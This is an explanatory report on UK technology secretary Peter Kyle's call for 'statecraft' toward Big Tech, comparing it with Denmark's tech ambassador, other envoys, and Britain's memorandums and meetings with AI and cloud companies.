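# Peter Kyle's call for "statecraft" toward Big Tech

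## What Peter Kyle said in November 2024

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told a newspaper that the British government had to bring "a sense of statecraft" to its dealings with the largest technology companies, an approach it had "in the past reserved for dealing with other states". These companies, known as Big Tech, are chiefly the American firms Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The remark took up only a few sentences of the interview, but people kept arguing about it because some took it as a plain description of the companies' power and others as an admission that an elected government must negotiate with businesses it ought to govern.

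Kyle, the MP for Hove and Portslade, took charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when Labour came to power in July 2024, as the technology news site UKTN recounts in *Creating a digital government* (2025). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up the department in 2023. Under Kyle, it paid for much of Britain's publicly funded research, ran the government's digital services and made policy on AI and online safety. He therefore dealt with Big Tech as a regulator, as a customer and as a minister seeking investment. Kyle held the post until September 2025.

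### Where the words come from

The fullest version of Kyle's remark is in *Are big tech companies becoming more powerful than nation states?* (2024), a newsletter that the business journalist Chris Blackhurst wrote for the consultancy Sodali on 14 November. Blackhurst credits The Times. In his version, Kyle says he cannot sit in his office and "instruct that world to do what I want it to do", as earlier secretaries of state could. Kyle says he is probably the first to deal with companies "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation". He concludes that ministers should show some humility, and ends with the sentence about statecraft.

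The Times is the most likely source of the interview. The blog Velcro City also traces the remark to a Times article, but its author copied the wording from Blackhurst, so it is hardly independent evidence. *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close to Big Tech*, in the London business paper City AM, cites the Financial Times for a similar remark that the companies "are larger than some nation states" and that government needs to engage with statecraft. City AM gives no date for the remark, and Kyle may well have said much the same thing to both papers. John Naughton, in The Guardian's *Cringing before the tech giants is no way to make Britain an AI superpower* (2025), quotes the words "sense of humility" and "statecraft" without naming an outlet. None of these writers credits The Guardian with the interview.

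Kyle clearly held this view, whichever paper reported it. He stated it to MPs on 3 December 2024, and the official transcript is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

### Power, method and status

Statecraft is the conduct of relations with other powers by negotiation, incentives and pressure. Sovereignty is a state's final authority to make and enforce law within its territory. Governments often use the tools of statecraft on bodies that have no sovereignty. They bargain with trade unions over pay and with carmakers such as Nissan over where to build the next factory, without implying that these bodies are states.

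Kyle said plainly that the companies have great bargaining power, and he recommended negotiating with them. The separate claim that they should have a status like that of states came from his readers. Blackhurst wrote that countries like Britain "must treat them in the same way they would a nation state". Naughton, a critic, drew the same conclusion, introducing it with "in other words". City AM described Kyle as suggesting that Britain deal with the companies "like sovereign powers".

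In the words Blackhurst quotes, Kyle applies to companies a way of working that governments use with states. Giving companies a status like that of a state would go further, perhaps to formal recognition, treaties or immunity from British courts, and Kyle proposed none of these. Denmark did not go that far either when it appointed a "tech ambassador" to the industry in 2017. In April 2026 the British government said that it does not treat companies as sovereign states.

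Kyle's critics can point to one phrase. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ministers had previously used this sort of statecraft only "Secretary of State to Secretary of State", which likens a chief executive to a foreign minister. The comparison is about protocol, which a government can extend without granting any legal standing, but it is easy to see why it grated.

Blackhurst wrote that diplomacy was replacing the threat of new legislation, and Naughton presented this as Kyle's own position. Kyle did not say this in the quoted remark, and it fits poorly with his statements to Parliament at the time that he would legislate.

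### From spending to statecraft

Kyle's argument in the interview starts from the claim that ministers can no longer instruct Big Tech companies. As a statement about law, this is wrong, and Kyle knew it, because that same autumn he had used a power that would make companies prove that their algorithms were keeping abusive intimate images offline. He must have meant something more practical. In December he told MPs that he could not make algorithms safe just by legislating in Whitehall, and that Britain could not do it alone. The companies' headquarters and the government with the most influence over them are both abroad.

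His other reason was that legislation is slow, which may be a better reason because it doesn't depend on how large the companies are. *Peter Kyle*, Fraser's interview with him for Parliament's magazine The House, reports his complaint that Britain's online safety law took five years to pass and that the guidance would probably need another 18 months. He called it absurd to legislate in one "big bang every seven or eight years". He also told Fraser that he had sat with the people building the most advanced AI models, and that none could say what their technology would be able to do in three months. If that is so, it makes sense to have some humility about writing detailed rules.

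Kyle's remark itself, though, relied on a claim about money, which can be checked. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, put the government's science budget at £20.4 billion. Kyle's own figure, "over £20 billion", is for the financial year 2025/26, according to a note to the transcript of the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). £20.4 billion is about $26 billion at $1.28 to the pound, roughly the average rate for 2024. The companies' annual reports for 2024 contain the figures to compare with this.

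| Spender | Period | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, all departments | 2025/26 | about $26 billion |
| Microsoft | year to June 2024 | $29.5 billion |
| Meta | 2024 | $43.9 billion |
| Alphabet | 2024 | $49.3 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 | $88.5 billion ("technology and infrastructure") |

Kyle was right about each of the four companies individually, though Microsoft spent only slightly more than the British government. The British figure is from a later year than the companies' figures, but since Kyle called it a record, the mismatch if anything makes the government's spending look better by comparison. Amazon's figure overstates its research spending because it includes much of the cost of running its computing infrastructure. The weak part of Kyle's claim is "probably the first". Alphabet spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, well above Britain's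 record budget three years later, so his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, was already dealing with a company that outspent the state.

Comparing research budgets is fairer than the more popular comparison of a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which people use to claim that the company is bigger than the country. Market value is the price of all a company's shares at one moment, and it reflects investors' guesses about profits many years away. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a single year. Comparing them is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Research budgets are both yearly spending on roughly the same activity, although a company's total includes engineers who improve an advertising system, while much of the government's money goes to universities.

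But the spending gap alone doesn't show that Britain needs statecraft. The British state spends well over £1 trillion a year in total, and it can tax, fine and ban companies however large their research budgets are. The gap gives the companies bargaining power only if Britain wants something they have.

Kyle gave evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked him how Britain would keep "sovereign capability" when a few companies dominate computing. The question concerned technology sovereignty, a country's practical ability to control the technology it depends on, or to do without it. Kyle answered that government had to be clear about which data must stay in the country, and that smaller suppliers should find a healthy market. He also said that the three big providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could invest in infrastructure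 on an "astonishing" scale, and that he wanted to attract that investment. He said that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion investors had pledged at the government's summit in October was directly for AI.

A minister who hopes for data centres has a reason to be polite to the companies that build them. Their leverage comes more from that hope than from the research gap itself. A government partly chooses to give them this leverage, because it would have less to lose by confronting them if it wanted less from them.

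### A privilege and not a right

Kyle sounded less humble in the House interview, which dates from the weeks before the American election of 5 November, when Elon Musk, the owner of X, was still campaigning for Donald Trump. He told Fraser that access to Britain's economy and society "is a privilege" and "not a right", and that companies should make their products safe before releasing them. Asked how the government would show displeasure with companies that fell short, he said that everything was on the table. He also spoke of "state to business" diplomacy as the way to manage the effects of AI.

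These lines can be reconciled, because statecraft ordinarily includes using market access as leverage. States routinely do this to one another, and a minister who describes access as a privilege is reminding the other side what it could lose. It is less clear that the threat was credible. Kyle never said what a company would have to do to lose the privilege, and it is hard to imagine a British government blocking Google.

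Kyle made his fullest statement on 3 December, at the end of a two-hour hearing. Josh Simons, a Labour MP, asked whether existing law could cope with algorithms that spread disinformation, as they had during that summer's riots. Kyle replied that everything on the committee's table, including the pens, had to be proven safe before anyone could sell it, while online companies had grown up without any such rule. He said changing this would take statecraft towards other governments, "particularly the United States", and towards the companies. With the companies, the purpose was to explain what ministers were doing and to come to understand the companies and their culture.

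Explaining and understanding are routine diplomacy, and Kyle named nothing that Britain would offer or withhold. He did immediately repeat the line about privilege, and he pointed to age verification rules that the regulator, Ofcom, would bring in the following summer. So he had law in mind as well as conversation. Moments later Onwurah asked whether he could encourage Musk to come and give evidence, if he had any direct contact with him.

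### The promised AI bill

Kyle promised an AI bill three times in a month, which is the best evidence that he did not mean diplomacy to replace legislation. Labour's manifesto had committed the party to binding rules for the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Kyle explained to the Lords on 5 November what this meant. The leading developers had already signed a voluntary code on testing, and he would make it legally binding, requiring them to submit new models to a government safety institute before release. He would also turn Britain's own AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body with some independence from ministers. He renewed the pledge the next day at a Financial Times conference on AI, and in December he repeated both parts to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He told the MPs that no one could go on television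 and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code.

He then reassured the industry, which he said "might be listening", that the law would not raise the level of regulation and would only enshrine what the companies had already accepted. Under this approach, government first agrees the terms with the companies, and Parliament then makes them compulsory. The terms may seem too soft, since the companies had helped to set them, but Kyle was not giving up on law.

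By December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. Kyle had left the department more than a year earlier, and Andy Burnham had become prime minister. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that presented itself as a world leader on AI regulation while it struggled to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

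The closest measure to Kyle's plan is a new clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which grew out of a request Kyle made in his first days in office. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). It reaches further than Kyle's plan, but it would let ministers choose when to act rather than require every developer to submit its models before release.

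The government chose to wait for other countries on a dedicated AI law. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common standards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before bringing in any AI law at home.

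On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls on the BBC for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, and that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict access to overseas technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026) quoted him in the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

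Kyle, too, had said that Britain could not manage alone, but he saw that as a reason to practise statecraft while also passing a law. Reynolds later saw it as a reason not to pass one. In 2024 Kyle warned companies that their access to Britain was a privilege, while in 2026 Reynolds worried about Britain's access to the companies' models.

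## Earlier attempts at diplomacy with technology companies, 2017 to 2024

Denmark tried something close to Kyle's idea seven years before he spoke. In early 2017 its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced in the HuffPost article *TechPlomacy* that he would appoint a "Tech Ambassador". He wrote that Danish diplomats, who already kept up a dialogue with countries, now needed "prioritized and comprehensive relations" with companies such as Google, Facebook, Apple and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. He insisted that the move was not symbolic. The policy, which he called TechPlomacy, also made technology a priority for all Danish embassies.

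In May Samuelsen gave the job to Casper Klynge, a diplomat who had been ambassador to Indonesia. According to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017), Samuelsen reasoned that the American companies were much richer than some of the countries with which Denmark has ordinary diplomatic relations. Klynge argued in SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017) that the top firms have more international influence than many countries, so relations with them are increasingly important.

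### An embassy to an industry

Klynge said in The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018) that Denmark was trying to treat the companies in a way "comparable to" how it would treat another country or an international organisation. This included a broad dialogue that covered disagreements as well as shared interests.

Comparable treatment still left technology companies far from equal in status to states. An ambassador normally presents credentials to a head of state, whose government can refuse to accept him. Klynge was accredited to the companies only in effect. Google could decline to meet him, but it could not formally accredit him or give his staff immunity from prosecution, and his legal position in California depended on the US government.

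Klynge had a global mandate and about twenty staff: roughly a dozen in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, with a presence planned in Nairobi. Much of their work was reporting. Klynge called the office a "clearinghouse or forward operating base" that found out what the industry was about to produce and sent the information home so that ministries could prepare. He said commercial work, chiefly encouraging investment in Denmark, took only 5 or 10 per cent of his time. He did not seek conflict with the companies, and said that Denmark favoured light regulation and worried about particular things the big companies did, not about their size.

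The interview came weeks after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly gathered the data of 87 million Facebook users. Klynge thought the backlash might be a "blessing in disguise", because the companies could no longer claim to be neutral. But he wondered whether they would stay as forthcoming once press coverage faded. If he was right to worry, public anger was at least part of the reason they were willing to talk.

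The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and a company that broke it risked heavy fines or exclusion from a market of 500 million people. Companies can more easily ignore a small country's envoy who can't threaten similar penalties. Britain left the EU in 2020 and now has to make such threats on its own.

### Whether the companies wanted an ambassador

Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies judged the first phase of Denmark's tech diplomacy a failure. In *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief that followed Denmark's new strategy of early 2021, they wrote that Denmark had set out to treat the companies as quasi-states, that is, in some ways like states. But the companies "did not want to engage in diplomatic relations", and poor access to their leaders harmed Denmark's ambitions.

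Fejerskov and Schott offer no evidence for this. They name no company that turned Klynge away, don't say how many meetings he had, and quote nobody from his office. Their account doesn't show whether chief executives refused to see him, passed him to their lobbyists, or met him politely and did nothing afterwards.

The judgement is still plausible. Governments receive one another's ambassadors partly because they want the same courtesy for their own. A company with customers in most countries gains little from having its chief executive meet the envoy of a country of fewer than six million people, especially when it has a department for dealing with governments.

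Fejerskov and Schott advised Denmark to stop trying to change the companies through conversations with their leaders, and instead to concentrate on inequalities that technology makes worse and work through the EU and the UN. They also criticised Denmark for mixing political pressure with help for Danish business. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Klynge's figure of 5 or 10 per cent, although even a small commercial role may have affected what the companies expected of him.

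Klynge left at the start of 2020, as ScandAsia (2020) reported, and Denmark did not name a successor until August. Microsoft hired him to run its government affairs in Europe. His move shows a weakness in the comparison with states, because a company can recruit the ambassador, along with everything he has learned about how his government thinks, while a diplomat who finishes a posting in Paris does not usually go on to work for the French foreign ministry. It doesn't show that he had been soft on Microsoft.

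His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, was 33 and came from the World Economic Forum. In The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, Jeppe Kofod, by then foreign minister, called for a new strategy that would let Danish values shape technology "and not the other way around".

She gave a more favourable account of the post on 7 September 2021, in evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* (2021). She told the MPs that there was a "power asymmetry" between companies and states, part of which was that the companies know a great deal about us while we know little about them. Governments therefore had to talk to the companies to regulate them well. But she denied that this made companies the equals of states. Governments have "the prerogative and the responsibility to lead and govern", she said, and companies do not.

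She also gave examples of how her office had used its contacts at company headquarters. It had asked for the removal of compromising videos of Afghans who had helped Danish forces, a request that may have mattered a great deal in the weeks around the fall of Kabul. It had also made sure that Denmark's coronavirus passport app was readily available.

This doesn't directly contradict Fejerskov and Schott, who wrote about company leaders, and mainly about Klynge's years. Staff at headquarters may well answer an urgent call even when the chief executive is out of reach. Engtoft Larsen was also describing her own office, and the requests were easy to grant because neither required a company to give up revenue or change how its product worked.

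She also claimed that the office had made Danish ministries cooperate faster on technology, and had contributed to a government white paper and to Denmark's negotiations in the EU. These benefits may be more durable, because they don't depend on the companies' goodwill. She was working to a three-year strategy with 21 performance indicators, since the public would not wait a decade for results.

### Denmark by 2026

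In March 2024 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a new strategy, *Udenrigsministeriets strategi for teknologisk diplomati* (2024). Its new priorities included Europe's own technological future. The ambassador, who had by then taken the surname Meldgaard, told Euronews that tech diplomacy was "more important than ever" in the new geopolitical reality. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador still called Silicon Valley an epicentre of the industry, but wanted to do more in Europe and elsewhere.

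*Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' current description of the work, lists offices in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen and no longer mentions Beijing. It divides the work between direct dialogue with companies and work with other governments through the EU, NATO, the UN and bilateral partnerships. Denmark and Australia together lead an international network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its yearly retreat. The ministry still holds, as it did in 2017, that the companies' power "rivals nation states", but it now puts much more of its effort into alliances.

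The ministry's organisation chart of 21 August 2026 lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of the Techplomacy unit. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* gives Meldgaard's new job as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company. Both of Denmark's tech ambassadors have now gone on to work in the technology industry, though Sparrow Quantum is not a Big Tech company.

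Denmark has meanwhile started trying to depend less on the American companies. In 2025 the digital affairs minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, planned to move her whole ministry from Microsoft Office to the free LibreOffice within months, according to The Record's *Danish government agency to ditch Microsoft software in push for digital independence*. Copenhagen and Aarhus, the two largest municipalities, had announced similar plans. Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows* explained that the ministry would keep the Windows operating system, which made the plan narrower than some headlines suggested. Olsen also kept the option of returning to Microsoft if the change proved too complicated.

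The sums are small so far. The 2026 budget set aside 80 million kroner, roughly £9 million, for a digital sovereignty plan running to 2029, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Digital sovereignty*. In *DIU Alm.del*, an answer to a parliamentary committee, the finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, put the state's spending on Microsoft software and cloud services at about 487 million kroner for 2025. The plan's average annual cost is about 4 per cent of that amount.

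Wammen's figures for both software and cloud fall by 2 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027. Such a uniform decline looks more like a standard budgeting assumption than a plan to leave. He did mention a pilot project for an open-source alternative, and PA Consulting's *Digital suverænitet i den offentlige sektor* (January 2026) analysed for Danish authorities what others had learned from changing suppliers.

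Denmark is also paying for AI capacity at home. Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026) reports that DCAI, the company that operates the Gefion supercomputer, secured a €67 million investment in November 2026. The Danish IT company Netcompany became a shareholder alongside Denmark's export and investment fund and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Gefion runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, so the investment only partly reduces Denmark's dependence on foreign technology.

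That June, the US government had ordered the AI developer Anthropic to close its Fable 5 model to everyone who was not American, which showed why the Danes were worried. Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argued in Computerworld's *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model* (2026) that the order destroyed the illusion that AI is a product Denmark buys. He described it instead as a geopolitical piece that Denmark does not own. An ambassador to companies could have done little about the order, even with good relations with Anthropic, because the decision came from Washington.

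### Britain's technology envoys

Britain followed Denmark to California at the end of 2020, when the technology entrepreneur Joe White became its consul general in San Francisco and its first technology envoy to the United States. White was titled envoy to a country, whereas Klynge's title referred to an industry. A consulate general also spends much of its effort on trade and investment, which Klynge said took up very little of his time.

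Australia offers a third model. Tobias Feakin, its ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology, was appointed in late 2016 and gave evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee alongside Engtoft Larsen in 2021. He worked mainly with governments in the Indo-Pacific and with UN bodies. Australia's spending on helping its neighbours with cyber security and technology had grown from $4 million over four years to almost $100 million over a similar period. Feakin also dealt with the platforms, and told the committee that some conversations, such as those on encryption, became "really quite sharp and difficult".

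All of these envoys talk to companies, but for different purposes. An envoy who promotes trade wants the company's money and has a reason to avoid quarrels. One who works with governments wants common rules and goes to companies largely for information and support. The Danish ambassador's role was to raise concerns with companies about their own conduct. Kyle would later want both investment and better conduct from the same firms, which is a harder position to negotiate from.

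Rishi Sunak's government promised more envoys in its international technology strategy of 22 March 2023. The first priority in the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), was data and five technologies, including AI and semiconductors. The other priorities were international partnerships, rules based on British values, help for developing countries, economic growth and security. As part of the growth priority, ministers wanted to persuade technology companies to raise capital and invest in Britain.

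In the statement, ministers presented authoritarian governments as the adversary and industry as a partner. They did not mention any imbalance of power between companies and the British state. Kyle's remark the following year was therefore a change in how a British minister described Big Tech, even though Britain had kept an envoy near the companies' headquarters for years.

### A seat at the table

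The political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, had by then turned the Danish premise into a theory. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest technology companies are geopolitical actors in their own right, with a kind of sovereignty over the digital world. Two years later, he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, applied the argument to AI. The London think tank Chatham House summarises their "technopolar" world as one in which power comes from control of computing capacity, algorithms and data as well as from capital and territory.

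Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governments should bring the companies into the institutions that govern AI. They argued that the technology changes too quickly, and its makers hold too much of the expertise, for states to write workable rules without them. States would keep a final veto, so the companies would not be equals. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection, at the time, and might have filled one of the proposed seats himself. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, though Engtoft Larsen made much the same point about expertise.

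Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, objected in 2024 that this picture leaves out how far states still determine what companies can do. American export controls affect where the industry builds factories and develops advanced chips. India shuts down internet access during unrest and increasingly influences what social networks censor. The order on Fable 5 two years later fits her argument well. Her main examples, the United States, India and China, show that technology companies have not replaced states, but these countries are much more powerful than most. Her argument is less helpful to the Danish or British government, which has far less to threaten companies with.

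Maddox also pointed out that states have to answer politically for decisions that companies now make. A veto only partly deals with this, because voters cannot remove a chief executive and companies that help draft the rules can weaken them long before ministers have anything to veto.

Britain had already tried a limited version of the idea, giving technology companies a part in negotiations but not the status of states. It invited the leading AI developers to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but only governments signed the summit's declaration. The companies signed separate voluntary safety commitments in Seoul the following May.

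## Reactions and practice while Kyle was technology secretary, to September 2025

Chris Blackhurst was one of the first to comment on Kyle's remark, and did not seem to object to the changes he thought would follow. If diplomacy was replacing the threat of legislation, he wrote in his Sodali newsletter, chief executives should expect softer language, slower decisions and more conversations in private. He advised other companies to treat Big Tech firms as "ambassadors" with access to senior levels of government. He also expected more technology bosses to join government bodies, and noted that the British head of a big technology company already chaired the one advising on industrial strategy.

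In his January 2025 column for The Guardian, John Naughton called Kyle's attitude a "servile cringe" and a form of appeasement, which he defined as being nice to a crocodile in the hope that it will eat you last. Six days earlier, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had accepted all 50 points of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Naughton thought much of the plan sensible, if expensive. He also accepted Kyle's premise that a few giant corporations, none of them British, dominate AI, and that their power comes from their data centres as well as their money and staff. Countries that want to work in this field therefore "have to get along with them".

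Naughton objected to how Kyle negotiated, especially to his giving up the threat of new laws, although Kyle was still promising an AI bill. Naughton didn't explain how a minister could get along with the companies without cringing. The agreements Kyle made with them over the following months are better evidence than his tone.

### The agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 13 February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They would also continue joint research on security risks with the government's AI Security Institute, and look for further ways to work together on science, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI.

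OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July that Kyle and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had signed a second memorandum. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader than the first and includes possible projects in justice, defence and education. OpenAI might also take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. Both memorandums end by stating that they are voluntary, are not legally binding and do not prejudice future procurement decisions. Neither contains a sum of money or a deadline.

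The partnership with Google Cloud, which Kyle announced on 9 July, sounded more substantial. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, Google would help public bodies leave outdated systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, would work with the government's technical experts. Kyle said the partnership could lead Google to invest hundreds of millions of pounds in public sector technology.

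When The Stack, a technology news site, asked what the partnership was, a government spokesperson said it contained no specific commercial agreement and was not covered by the Procurement Act, the law on public purchasing. The training would be voluntary, through a free online platform that Google already ran. In return Google gained "a visible position in the public sector market", which it needed because it had won £1 million of work under one recent purchasing framework, against £365 million for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

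The government had a reasonable motive, since a second strong supplier would help it bargain with Amazon. But free help can also lead to paid contracts. The Stack noted that the American data company Palantir first worked for the government for £1 in 2020 and three years later won a £330 million contract for a single NHS data platform, though it had to compete for the contract.

### A memorandum, a treaty and a contract

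The OpenAI memorandum commits the two sides to much less than a treaty or a procurement contract would.

| OpenAI memorandum | Typical treaty | Typical procurement contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties:** a government department and a company | States or international organisations | A public body and a supplier |
| **Adoption:** the two sides "will collaborate to identify opportunities" to use AI | Each state undertakes to do specific things | The supplier must deliver a named service at an agreed price |
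| **Infrastructure:** the work "may include exploring" a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones | Each state accepts duties over sites, funding or access | The supplier must meet specifications and delivery dates |
| **Technical information:** the two sides may set up a new programme for sharing it | States accept binding rules on protecting what they receive | Courts can enforce the confidentiality terms |
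| **Legal effect:** voluntary, with no effect on future procurement | International law binds the states, and Parliament can normally object before ratification | Domestic law binds both sides, and courts can award damages |
| **Duration and exit:** no terms | Terms on entry into force and withdrawal | Fixed dates and terms for ending the contract early |

DSIT's ordinary purchases are quite different from the OpenAI memorandum. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contracts register, lists a £3.9 million DSIT contract for Google's cloud platform from 31 October 2023 to 30 October 2026. The terms on which Google Cloud (2026) sells to public bodies cover pricing, billing, technical support and acceptable use. The memorandum covers none of these.

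The OpenAI memorandum most resembles the non-binding memorandums that governments sign with each other. Britain and the United States agreed one on technology in September 2025, and the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* calls the two governments "Participants", a word that officials often prefer to "Parties" when they don't want to create a treaty. Universities, charities and local councils also sign memorandums, which weakens the argument that OpenAI was treated somewhat like a state because it received a diplomatic document.

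Even a binding agreement with a government would not have made OpenAI a quasi-state. Britain argued at the International Court of Justice that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two countries, but in 1952 the court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

The memorandums still had practical effects. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. This doesn't show that the memorandum won Anthropic the job, although months of working with a department must help a company learn what the department wants. DSIT continued to sign memorandums after Kyle left, and published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*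 in December 2025.

### The complaint about dependence

Ministers presented the OpenAI agreement as a step towards "sovereign AI", a phrase that OpenAI was also using to sell its services to governments. Donald Campbell, who works for the legal campaign group Foxglove, asked in *Keir Starmer’s Government is Sleepwalking Britain* how handing more digital infrastructure to an American company could achieve this. He pointed out that in March OpenAI had urged the White House to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI and had criticised British and EU regulators. He thought Britain would become a "rule taker" from Silicon Valley.

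Campbell overstated the legal effect of the deals with Google and OpenAI when he wrote that they bound the country and opened up its data to train the companies' tools. The OpenAI memorandum is not binding and does not grant the company any data. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that ministers could still accept a rival offer from Anthropic. It also suggested that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it. Such dependence grows as staff build their work around one product and switching becomes harder, and a clause about future procurement does little to stop it.

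In *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (2025), Kyle complained about old contracts that locked up public data and let suppliers raise prices every year. He presented cloud services as the way out, although they can lock customers in too. Two months later, in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, he warned that without its own AI industry Britain would "always be beholden to others". He wanted Britain to avoid buying off-the-shelf from overseas for military technology, the NHS and data protection. His answer included British supercomputers, but in the same speech he welcomed the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic as a vote of confidence.

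### Twenty-eight meetings

The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (May 2025) counted Kyle's meetings with people in or close to the technology industry. He held 28 between July and December 2024, a rate nearly 70 per cent higher than that of his predecessor, Donelan. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each attended five, and Meta four. Five meetings in early August dealt with online disinformation during that summer's riots, and almost all the rest were about "investment", "opportunities" or both.

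Such a count shows who met Kyle but very little about what they obtained. A new technology secretary would probably meet many technology companies whatever his views. The subjects of the meetings are more revealing, and they support the idea that Kyle mostly approached the companies as possible investors.

Tim Flagg, chief executive of UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, told The Guardian that a handful of global companies could directly influence Downing Street's thinking while thousands of smaller ones went unheard. UKAI has an interest in making this claim, but wider figures partly support it. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation that used freedom of information requests, found that ministers across government held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the same six months. Two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had 24 meetings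 between them. Smaller firms therefore had some access through these groups, but far less, and techUK also represents large companies.

Kyle answered his critics in the Google Cloud speech. He said he would "plead guilty" to meeting the sector more than his predecessor had, and that meeting technology companies was his job. He then described the 28 meetings as "around twice a week", but 28 meetings in six months is about one a week, so he overstated how often he met the industry.

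Kyle's most convincing argument for statecraft was probably about buying power, because it relied on something the government controls. He said that public bodies spend £21 billion a year on technology, and that hundreds of them negotiate alone with Big Tech and often pay the full list price. If one minister bargained for them all, the companies would have more to lose by refusing a discount. The Google partnership was weak evidence that this approach worked, since it fixed no prices.

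The meetings became more frequent in 2025. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 between January and March with seven American companies, up from ten in the previous quarter. Google and Anthropic had four each. DSIT replied that it made "no apologies" for regular engagement, which it said had helped attract £44 billion of AI investment.

### The offer to Amazon

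Documents obtained by Democracy for Sale describe a video call that Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held with four AWS executives in September 2024. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, asked for their views on the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA was then examining both AWS's position in cloud computing and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Kyle acknowledged that the regulator was independent, but described himself as the "sector's champion" and said that he "would advocate" for Amazon.

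Later that month the CMA dropped the Anthropic case. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reported that the deal did not meet the legal threshold for a deeper review. Nothing public shows that Kyle raised the case with the CMA after the call, although the sequence looks bad. He had met the regulator on 16 July, a week after a meeting with Amazon, according to the dates in DSIT's *FOI2025-00300*, but that was two months before he made the offer.

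The cloud inquiry also continued, and in July 2025 it concluded that the CMA should act on Microsoft and AWS. Kip Meek, who led it, resigned in January 2026, a year early, citing the lack of progress since the findings and fears for the regulator's independence, Tech Policy Press reported. Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, had become the CMA's interim chair in January 2025 after ministers reportedly pushed out his predecessor. As business secretary, Kyle later made Gurr his preferred candidate for the permanent post, according to Tech Policy Press.

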